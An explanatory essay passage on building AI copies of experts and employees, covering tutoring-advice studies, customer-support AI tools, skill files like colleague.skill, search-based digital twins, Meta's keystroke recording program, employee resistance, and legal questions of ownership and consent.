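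The clearest gain was in tone. In the first test, the advice from transcripts beat the advice from interviews by 0.45 points on caring and 0.12 on sounding human. The difference of 0.17 on usefulness could be due to chance. In the second test, the advice from transcripts was 0.82 points better on caring but not significantly better on usefulness. About 60 percent of the replies by novices who read it began with a remark such as "Good try", compared with about 40 percent for novices whose advice came from the model's general knowledge.

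Teachers can easily put "praise the child's effort" into words, and novices do it too. The service's own tutors praised wrong answers so routinely that Wang and colleagues searched for phrases like "good try" to find the children's mistakes. The researchers had also asked the teachers to make the tutors' replies "more useful and caring" when developing the framework, so some of the warmth in the teachers' replies may reflect that request.

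The teachers' framework only listed options, with encouragement as one of eleven strategies, while the model's advice explained what to do at each step. When the model was limited to three steps, its advice was not significantly better than the framework in either test. Part of the model's advantage may therefore come from clearer instructions rather than better knowledge of how teachers think.

Wang and colleagues had also used the framework to guide GPT-4. A teacher chose the options that suited each mistake, and GPT-4 wrote a reply to match. Other teachers then compared such replies with the original tutor's, without knowing who or what had written them, on a scale from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). GPT-4 averaged 0.51 on its own, 0.83 with a teacher's choices, and only 0.26 with choices picked at random. The skill therefore lay largely in knowing which strategy fitted which child,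 a judgment that general advice leaves to the reader.

The experts' own replies averaged 1.02 in that comparison, higher than any model's. In Cho's first test, the experts' replies scored 0.68 points below GPT-4o's when it was given the advice from transcripts, and barely above GPT-4o's when it was given no advice. The two studies used different models and defined usefulness differently. Cho and colleagues added that a useful reply should lead children to correct themselves instead of giving them the answer. The teachers also found a single message too short to carry out their strategies, so scoring one message at a time may undervalue them.

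Whichever rating is fairer, the scores measure quality as a grader sees it, not fidelity to the teacher. A reply could score higher than the teacher's because it takes an approach the teacher would have rejected. The records would allow a better test, because they include the error, strategy and intention that teachers chose for each mistake. Researchers could check whether a model with the advice chooses the same strategy as a teacher more often than a model without it. They could also extract separate advice from each teacher's replies and see whether it predicts that teacher's choices better than it predicts a colleague's. Neither study tested whether children learned more.

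### Controls for copied style

To check whether the model had merely picked up the teachers' style, Cho and colleagues first varied the number of exchanges it read, from 1 to 320. With one to three exchanges, the resulting replies scored near or below the teachers' own and varied a good deal. With many more, they scored consistently higher, then stopped improving. The researchers take this learning curve as a sign that the model was finding patterns in the teachers' decisions. But a model would also need a fair number of examples to learn a style, so the curve fits both explanations. Reading a few exchanges seems to have been worse than reading none, since advice from general knowledge alone led to replies that scored about 0.39 points above the teachers'.

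Their second control replaced the advice extracted from transcripts with four sets of tips from university websites, two on correcting students in any subject and two on teaching writing. The researchers also tested the writing tips with mathematical terms swapped in. The extracted advice beat both versions of the writing tips by 0.21 to 0.59 points, but it did not significantly beat the general tips overall. It was 0.40 and 0.60 points better than the two general sets on usefulness, though one of those sets scored higher on caring. When the researchers let the model search all 420 training exchanges, its advice beat every alternative overall.

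The difference in usefulness is the best evidence that the advice contained something specific to teaching math, beyond a friendly tone. But it does not show that this came from the teachers, because GPT-4o already had a good deal of knowledge about math teaching before it was given any transcripts. Comparing the usefulness of advice from transcripts with that of advice from general knowledge would test this more directly.

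### Learning from chats and their outcomes

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied a tool in everyday use at a large company that sells software to small businesses. The company's support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. The tool reads the conversation and suggests replies and relevant company documents, which agents can use, edit or ignore.

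The tool's makers started with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and trained it further on the company's past chats. Each chat came with its outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and chats by top performers counted for more. In its simplest form, this kind of weighting changes the cloning objective to

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

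where $w_i$ is larger when the agent in the $i$-th example is a top performer. Suppose a fifth of the chats about a login problem come from top performers, who always ask a question first, and the other agents always go straight to a standard fix. Plain cloning gives asking a question a probability of 0.2. If each top performer's chat counts five times, the probability rises to

$$\frac{5 \times 0.2}{5 \times 0.2 + 0.8} \approx 0.56$$

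and asking becomes the most probable action. The chess models that outplayed their teachers had no such help and relied on good moves being the most common. Here the weights can make a minority's skill prevail, but somebody has to measure performance to know whose chats deserve more weight. The tool is therefore not an example of pure behavioral cloning. Its makers also trained it to prefer empathetic replies and avoid unprofessional language, whatever the agents had done.

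Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 agents and 3 million chats. About 1,600 agents got the tool, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. They got it at different times because only two people trained agents to use it, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it:

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,\text{AI}_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \epsilon_{it}$$

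Here $y_{it}$ is the number of problems agent $i$ solved per hour in month $t$. $\delta_t$ accounts for busy or quiet months, $\alpha_i$ for lasting differences between agents, and $X_{it}$ for experience, while $\epsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. $\text{AI}_{it}$ is 1 if the agent had the tool that month and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ is the tool's effect, which was 0.30 more problems solved per hour, or 15 percent.

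Managers decided who got the tool first, which could bias the result if they picked agents who were about to improve. The researchers therefore also ran an analysis based on when each agent's team first got access, and the estimated effect was larger.

The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36 percent more problems per hour with the tool. After two months with it, new agents did as well as agents with more than six months of experience and no tool. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, and the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly.

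### Did the tool spread the best agents' methods?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed on top performers' methods. That would explain why it helped weak agents most and the best agents hardly at all, since the best already used those methods.

Agents also seem to have learned from the tool. During outages, they still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This effect grew with the number of months they had used the tool, and it appeared in agents who had followed many of its early suggestions but not in those who had mostly ignored them. The estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, and the customers who wrote in during outages may have had different problems.

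The researchers then measured how similar in meaning the agents' writing was, with 1 being identical. Similarity between the most and least skilled agents averaged 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it, and the less skilled agents had changed their writing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this only suggestive, since customers may have raised different topics. The most and least skilled agents also received suggestions from the same tool, so their writing would probably have converged even if the suggestions were unrelated to the best agents' habits. Comparing the weaker agents' later chats with what the best agents wrote before they had the tool would be a stronger test.

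Some of the benefit probably came from sources other than the top performers' know-how. The tool improved agents' English, especially in the Philippines, and a language model can do that without learning from anyone at the company. It also linked to technical documents, which may explain why it saved the most time on moderately rare problems. The study gives good evidence that the tool as a whole raised performance, but it can't separate the effect of the top performers' know-how from that of the language model's own abilities. It also did not measure how closely the suggestions matched what any particular agent would have written.

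### Why the best agents did worse

The small decline among the best agents might mean that the tool's suggestions were worse than the replies they would have written themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the suggestions may instead have distracted these agents, or tempted them to accept an adequate reply rather than write a better one.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a larger decline among the best agents in a randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks, the company gave 2,895 support agents a tool that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, while 3,045 others worked without it. All had been in the job for less than a year. Access to the tool raised the customer ratings of the lowest-rated fifth by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered those of the highest-rated fifth by 0.28. The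 best agents' customers also returned slightly more often with the same problem.

These agents worked on several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted this routine. They estimate that the best agents spent more time in other chats when they used the tool and took 9 percent longer to reply. The evidence for the extra time in other chats is weak, but the increase in repeat contacts came mostly within ten minutes of the chat, which would fit with customers feeling neglected. The researchers found no sign that the best agents had received worse suggestions than others. A good agent's work can therefore suffer even when the advice is sound, so the decline is poor evidence about how much of the best agents' skill a tool has captured.

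At the software company, the best agents followed the tool's suggestions more often over time, even though the quality of their chats had slipped. Their chats also served as training data for later versions of the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the tool during their study, but they warn that it could become worse at new problems if the best agents contribute fewer ideas of their own. Cloning one of these agents poses a similar problem, because chats from after the tool's arrival mix replies the agent wrote with replies the agent only accepted.

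## Companies that build AI copies of employees

The support tool at the software company blended the habits of thousands of agents. By 2026 companies were also building AI copies of individual employees, which colleagues could consult when the person was busy, on leave or had left the company. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) describes employers asking staff to turn their intuition and experience into prompts and workflows that keep running after the employees leave.

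Sellers call these products clones, twins or doubles, but they work in different ways. A *skill file* is a written description of how someone works, which a language model reads before it starts a task. A search assistant looks through a person's messages and documents each time someone asks a question. Both leave the underlying model unchanged. Meta instead recorded its employees' clicks and keystrokes as training data, and training changes a model's weights.

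| Method | What the model works from | Whose records | Behavioral cloning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill file | A summary of a few pages, placed in the prompt | One person's | No |
| Search assistant | Passages found for each question, placed in the prompt | One person's | No |
| Training on computer use | Weights fitted to recorded clicks and keystrokes | Many people's, in Meta's case | Yes, if the model learns to predict the recorded actions |

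The products sold as copies of one employee are therefore clones in the broad sense, but nobody trained them to predict that employee's decisions. Meta's program, which does not copy anyone in particular, comes closest to behavioral cloning.

### Skill files

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, introduced a format called skills in late 2025. Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 20 other AI labs have since adopted it, according to The World of Chinese. As *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) explains, a skill is a folder built around one text file, which contains a name, a description of up to 1,024 characters and a set of instructions, preferably under 500 lines. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, at first reads only each skill's name and description. If a description fits the task, the agent reads the instructions, which should be under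 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 English words. It opens other documents in the folder only when it needs them.

A skill normally explains a task, such as how to format a report. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer, wrote a program called colleague.skill that produces skills about people. Zhou told a Chinese news outlet that the program was a whim and took under four hours to write, Ben Jiang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The program spread as a dark joke among young office workers who were already worried about their jobs, and gained over 6,600 stars, the equivalent of likes, in its first five days on the code-sharing site GitHub.

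The joke became a serious project. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, describe how the program turns a coworker's records into a skill:

1. The user enters an alias for the coworker, perhaps a short description, and the source material, which can include chat logs, emails, work documents and screenshots. The program can import messages from Slack, WeChat and the Chinese office apps Feishu and DingTalk.
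2. A language model goes through the material for two purposes. It looks for how the person works, including standards, procedures and rules of thumb, and separately for how the person writes and deals with others.
3. The program saves the results as two documents that the user can read and edit, then combines them into one skill. An agent can also load either half alone.
4. The user corrects the skill in ordinary language, for example by typing "he would not say that". The program stores the scene, the wrong response and the right one, and keeps the old version in case the user wants it back.

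A skill based on an engineer who reviews code might include instructions for the agent to check how a program verifies its users and whether it exposes sensitive data before turning to minor matters.

By late May 2026, the project had about 18,500 stars, and its public gallery listed 215 skills. Zhou and colleagues do not treat these numbers as evidence of quality. They describe their claim as narrower than behavioral cloning, and say they have not shown that a skill reproduces anyone faithfully or improves anyone's work. They leave it to later studies to test whether a skill catches the same problems in code as the engineer it is based on.

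An AI copy of an employee resembles a 1980s expert system, except that a language model replaces the knowledge engineer and old messages replace the interviews. This avoids the shortage of interviewers. The model can also pick up things the expert never thought to mention, as long as there is evidence of them in the messages.

But a written summary does much less than training to make the copy match the person. Training penalizes a model for every recorded decision to which it assigns a low probability, and a skill file has no comparable check. If the insurance adjuster paid 18 of 20 similar claims, the file might record only that she usually pays them, leaving the agent to interpret "usually".

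The file is also very short. If each of her 1,000 claims runs to 500 words, they total half a million words, and a skill of the recommended length has room for less than 1 percent of that. A language model will probably leave out her denial late on a Friday, because it looks like an exception. It is harder to predict how the model will handle her trust in one repair shop. It might record that trust as a rule, or it might write that she checks estimates against the photographs, because a good adjuster does that. The second version would remove a systematic error that behavioral cloning keeps, but it would not describe how she actually works.

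A builder could reduce these problems by setting aside some of her claims, running the agent on them with the file, and revising the file wherever the agent's decisions differ from hers. Corrections from a coworker are a weaker check because they depend on the coworker's impression of her. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can introduce the bias of whoever makes them.

### Tests of skill files

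Kassis ran the most careful tests of skill files about named people, using files that describe well-known experts. Some of his results concern the method itself and probably apply to files about employees too.

When Kassis installed a skill and left his agent to decide whether to open it, the agent did so in only 5 of 16 runs. A company could therefore have an excellent description of its best engineer that its agent seldom reads. Telling the agent to load the skill each time solves this, but somebody has to know when the engineer's view is relevant.

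The program that writes the files normally checks each quotation against the source and drops those that do not match. When this check was switched off, 2 of 36 quotations were invented, both attributed to living people. With the check on, the program produced 34 quotations and invented none, but it attributed one real quotation to the wrong person or source. In an office, this kind of misattribution could credit an engineer with a rule that someone else proposed in a group chat.

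The agent misstated the expert's documented position on as many as 4 of 20 obscure questions when a model had written its profile from memory, but never when the file was based on real sources. A language model usually has no memory of an ordinary employee, so it would probably fill any gaps in that employee's file with what a typical person in the job does.

Kassis also wrote 16 new situations that called for applying the experts' principles. The agent scored between 94 and 100 percent on them with or without a file, so the test could not show whether a file transfers judgment. The result suggests that a good model would follow many of an expert's stated principles anyway, and that a file full of such principles adds little.

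### An AI worker in Shandong

A gaming company in Shandong, in eastern China, built an AI worker based on a former human resources specialist known as Xiao Yu. Caixin Global's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) reports that the company used her chat logs, documents and work habits. She had agreed to this as part of an internal experiment, according to Ynetnews' *AI ‘worker’ cloned from real employee sparks backlash*. An employee of the Chinese internet company Baidu was reportedly asked to build a similar copy before leaving.

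Yang Fangxian, the founder of the Chinese AI company 53AI, told Caixin Global that skills improve on older office automation because they consider context. His example was recognizing the type of meeting and choosing the right template for the notes. Most human resources specialists would choose the same template, so getting it right would not show that the copy had learned anything from Xiao Yu, though older programs may well have struggled with the task. The company does not appear to have published any comparison between the AI worker's decisions and hers.

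### Assistants that search a person's records

A search assistant keeps the original records instead of summarizing them in advance. When a colleague asks a question, the software searches for the most relevant messages and documents, adds them to the prompt, and has a language model answer from them in the employee's name. The answer can include details that would not fit in a short summary and, while the employee is still working, can draw on what they wrote yesterday. A skill file stays the same until someone updates it.

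Viven sells assistants of this kind. Josh Bersin, a human resources industry analyst who promotes the product, says one of its big uses is retaining information from people who leave. He also imagines asking the twin of his head of research to find out who on the team would like to join a new project. These uses mostly involve finding and passing on information, which a twin could do well without making decisions the way its owner would. Bersin expected companies to have replicas of all their key people within a year, but he gives no test of how closely a twin's answers match its owner's.

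Bloor Research, a technology analyst firm, gives every new employee a "Digital Me". These were modeled on Digital Richard, a text-based copy of the firm's Richard Skellett that answers questions for him at any hour and analyzes policy and workforce trends. The BBC reports that an analyst at the firm was able to retire in stages because a digital twin took over part of the workload. When a member of the marketing team went on maternity leave, colleagues used that person's twin and the firm did not hire a temporary replacement. Another 20 companies had been testing Digital Me.

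In MPA's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?*, Skellett says his twin is 100 times faster than he is, "like 500 Richards". The firm's brochure, Bloor Research's *Digital Me* (2026), promises one person working at 500 times the scale. The figures of 100 and 500 do not agree, and both describe the amount of work, not its quality or how closely it resembles his own. An ordinary chatbot also writes far faster than any analyst.

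The retirement and the maternity leave are better evidence because the firm relied on the twins for real work, but they do not show what the twins contributed. To test this, Bloor could give another analyst an ordinary assistant that searches the same documents but is not instructed to act as the retiring colleague. If the reports were just as good, the benefit would have come from keeping the documents, and imitating the colleague would have added little. Neither Bloor nor Viven appears to have published such a comparison, or any other test of fidelity or performance.

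Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the financial technology company Circle, used Claude to build his own double from his podcast interviews, his public writing and a collection of internal messages, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). At first it helped him write drafts. He was so impressed by how well it captured his way of thinking that he opened it to the company's more than 1,000 employees, who can test ideas on it before bringing them to him. He calls it the "Jeremy Allaire skill". The name suggests that the methods overlap in practice, since a skill folder can also contain documents for the model to consult.

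Allaire's impression is a reasonable start, but judgments of who a text sounds like are unreliable. Kassis asked four AI models which of two answers sounded more like a given expert. Two favored answers based on a stereotype of the expert over answers based on the expert's real work, and the other two showed no preference. For a firmer test, Allaire could decide on 50 proposals before seeing what his double recommends. He could then compare how often the double and plain Claude agree with him, since plain Claude might do so nearly as often.

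The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky has an AI copy called Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. When the journalist Sarah Kessler asked it about an imaginary company that made peanut brittle for children, it replied that her real customers were the parents. Many chatbots would give the same sensible advice, and only Rachitsky could say whether he would have given it.

Some people want more from an expert than answers. Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer at Harvard Business School, had too few office hours, so he offered students meetings with his AI double. The students wanted to meet Shipley himself, and he told The Straits Times that the arrangement "didn't go very well".

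### What a search can find

Kassis compared his skill files with a simple keyword search over the same sources. The files answered all 20 of the obscure questions correctly, and the search answered between 15 and 17, far more than the agent answered from memory. The difference between the files and the search could be due to chance. For recalling what someone has said, having the text therefore matters much more than how the software stores it.

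Recalling what someone said is different from deciding as they would. If a colleague asks the adjuster's assistant why the adjuster denied a claim after the unrecorded phone call, the search will find the claim but not the reason. The language model may then make up a plausible one. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did the same when they explained their choice of stockings, although they were explaining their own choice rather than someone else's.

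The assistant does better when a new claim resembles old ones. If the search finds ten similar claims with her decisions, the model can follow the pattern, which comes close to cloning without any training. How closely the model would follow her decisions is uncertain, since language-model copies of survey respondents tended to drift toward the model's usual answers. The search also has to find claims that are similar in the ways she cared about. If she judges by the angle of a dent and the search matches the make of the car, it will give the model the wrong claims.

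The search finds nothing on flood claims because she never handled one. The company can choose whether the assistant then reports that it found nothing or answers in her name from general knowledge. The first would be more useful to her colleagues.

### Meta's recordings of clicks and keystrokes

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) described the purpose of the program, which Meta called the Model Capability Initiative, as building AI agents that can do work tasks on their own. The software also took occasional screenshots, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

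Meta said that its models were good at research and coding but lacked some basic computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. In a statement in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), it said the models need "real examples of how people actually use" computers. Its leaders described a more ambitious goal. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said Meta wanted to "learn how smart people work", according to Global Neighbours' *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working*, a repost of Caixin's story. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described in a memo a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it.

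Recordings like these suit behavioral cloning because each screenshot is a situation and the next click or keystroke is the action. The trained model receives a screenshot, outputs an action, and repeats this with each new screen until the task is done. Ordinary office work may be better training material than careful demonstrations, because people often open the wrong menu and back out of it. The flight-simulator clones failed partly because the pilots' recordings contained too few such recoveries.

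If the software takes screenshots only occasionally, many clicks will have no matching screenshot, and a model can learn little from a click without knowing which button was there. The log also doesn't show whether the work was any good, so a model trained only by cloning would learn from careless and careful employees alike.

Meta's modest aim is much easier to reach this way than Zuckerberg's. Suppose an employee reviews requests and types either "approved" or "declined", two eight-letter words, equally often. A model that can spell both words but picks between them at random will predict the first letter half the time and the other seven every time, because the first letter determines the rest. It therefore predicts 7.5 of every 8 keystrokes, or about 94 percent, even though only the first letter depends on the employee's judgment. The copycat problem in cloned drivers had the same cause,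 which is that most actions can be predicted from the ones just before them.

The recordings might still contain the basis for such judgments, because keystrokes include the text of messages, documents and code. But a model would have to connect an approval with an email the employee read an hour earlier, and the screenshots may have missed that email.

To copy individual employees from these pooled records, Meta could have trained a separate model on each person's log, or given a single model an input identifying the person whose actions it was predicting, as the chess researchers did with their players' style numbers. But teaching an agent to use a dropdown menu requires neither, and the agent learns better with records from more people.

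It is not clear that any model learned from the recordings. Employees could not opt out at first. In early June, after a petition against the program drew more than 1,500 signatures, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open the recorded data, which included private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on June 22 that the company had stopped recording.

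By September, the program was still suspended and more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said taking part would be optional if the program returned. It has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained any model on them, so there is no result to judge for fidelity or performance.

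### How recording changes the record

Employees who expect a copy to take over their jobs have a good reason to hide their skill, unlike the pilots and chess players in earlier studies. Meta announced its program while it was planning to lay off about 10 percent of its staff, and opponents of the program called the company an "employee data extraction factory".

Chinese programmers responded to colleague.skill with tools to counter it. The best known, anti-distill, takes a document that an employee has written for the company's AI and removes the useful content while keeping the form. Its maker, a law graduate named Deng, told Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* that this is the tool's purpose. Employees keep their core knowledge, and the company still gets a document that looks professional.

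For example, the adjuster might know that one repair shop's estimates are reliable for doors but padded for paintwork, and that a driver who mentions the police before anyone asks usually has a report to show. A generic summary of her knowledge would replace these details with advice to examine repair estimates carefully and verify the driver's account. That advice is correct, but a language model could have written it without her, and an agent that reads it will act about the same as it would have otherwise.

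That makes the loss hard to notice. A clone trained on too few recordings usually makes odd mistakes that reveal the problem, like the autopilots that could not land, but an agent with an empty skill file still gives fluent and mostly reasonable answers because the language model fills the gaps. Her employer would discover the problem only by testing the agent on claims where her knowledge would change the answer.

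Employees can withhold knowledge from some cloning methods more easily than from others. The adjuster can write an empty manual, but she still has to decide claims. A clone trained on those decisions can learn that she questions the paintwork, even if she never writes it down, and she would have to do her job worse to hide it. But she can discuss difficult claims over the phone instead of by email. The information behind her best decisions then goes unrecorded, and any later clone will treat those decisions as random error.

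Letting employees pause the recording also distorts the record. Suppose a claims adjuster denies 5 percent of her 900 routine claims and 60 percent of her 100 sensitive ones. If she pauses the recording for every sensitive claim, the record omits only a tenth of her claims, but its overall denial rate falls from 10.5 percent to 5 percent. A clone trained on this record has no examples of how she handles sensitive claims and will tend to treat them as routine. Meta had good reason to allow pauses, since employees feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, but a model trained on the remaining data would have few examples of the tasks for which people paused.

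Copies can also affect the later records of the people they copy. Allaire's double helps him draft messages. If he adds those messages to its source material, the next version will partly imitate the previous one. The same problem arises when support agents accept suggested replies. Employees who consult the double first may also drop proposals that get a negative response from it, so Allaire never gets the chance to disagree.

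Nobody seems to have measured how much employees withhold. The popularity of anti-distill shows that the idea appeals to people, but not that they use it at work. *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning* (Yang Chen, 2026) lists employee resistance, less investment in skills and poorer knowledge sharing among the ways copying may harm companies. The effect on knowledge sharing is plausible, since an expert who stops writing things down for the AI also stops writing them down for colleagues.

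An expert's cooperation would produce a much better record than secret or compulsory recording can. Kassis suggests an agent that shadows a consenting expert for months and asks about decisions while the details are still fresh. The expert could then inspect and correct the resulting skill. To test the skill, Kassis would hold back later cases and compare the agent's choices with the expert's, including what each noticed and when each stopped looking for more evidence. For the adjuster, one question at the right moment would be enough to record the phone call.

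### Ownership and consent

An employer normally owns the reports and emails that employees write for it. A copy built from them might capture how a person communicates and makes judgments, and lawyers disagree about whether the employer owns those traits too. Bratt, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, asks whether a former employee could argue that a company that keeps using the copy is exploiting their professional persona. He writes that this is legally unsettled and advises employers to use the employment contract to define ownership, permitted uses and rights after the employee leaves.

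Yang Chen, of the City University of Hong Kong, distrusts that solution. Chen argues that a person who needs the job will sign, so contracts turn the unequal position of employer and employee into formal consent. Other laws appear to protect employees but mostly don't. Privacy law covers only narrow kinds of intrusive collection. Copyright and trade secret law often favor the employer, and the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity, rarely extends to how an ordinary employee works. Chen calls the overall effect a "rights mirage" and proposes permitting copying under conditions that include notice, real consent or bargaining, limits on use, and payment.

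In China, where colleague.skill brought the question to public attention, some scholars think existing law goes further. Wang Yegang, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, said that companies generally cannot require employees to train AI systems with their own skills, because this is not a necessary part of managing labor. *Digital avatars spark debates over human rights, ethics and job security* (Chen, 2026) reports that he also said a copy that uses someone's name, voice or identity may violate their personality rights. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University is less certain, and told Work in China that the subject falls in a gray area between labor law, intellectual property and digital governance. In the Shandong case, Xiao Yu's agreement may not be enough, since legal experts warned that using a worker's data without separate consent for that purpose may be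 unlawful.

Chinese courts have dealt more directly with job losses. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes a graphic designer in Guangzhou whose company dismissed him after AI took over his work. The court found the dismissal illegal, reasoning that employers cannot pass the risks of normal technological change on to employees. It ordered the company to pay 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 yuan (about $6,000) it had already paid him in severance. The ruling may make it more expensive to replace an employee with a copy, but it does not establish who owns the copy.

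Wang also said that people who find they have been copied can ask for deletion. How much deletion achieves depends on how the company made the copy. Deleting a skill file works only if nobody has passed on a copy. Removing a former employee's messages from a search assistant stops it from finding them. If the company has trained a model on recorded keystrokes, deleting the recordings doesn't change the model. To remove what the model learned from one person, the company would generally have to retrain it without that person's data.
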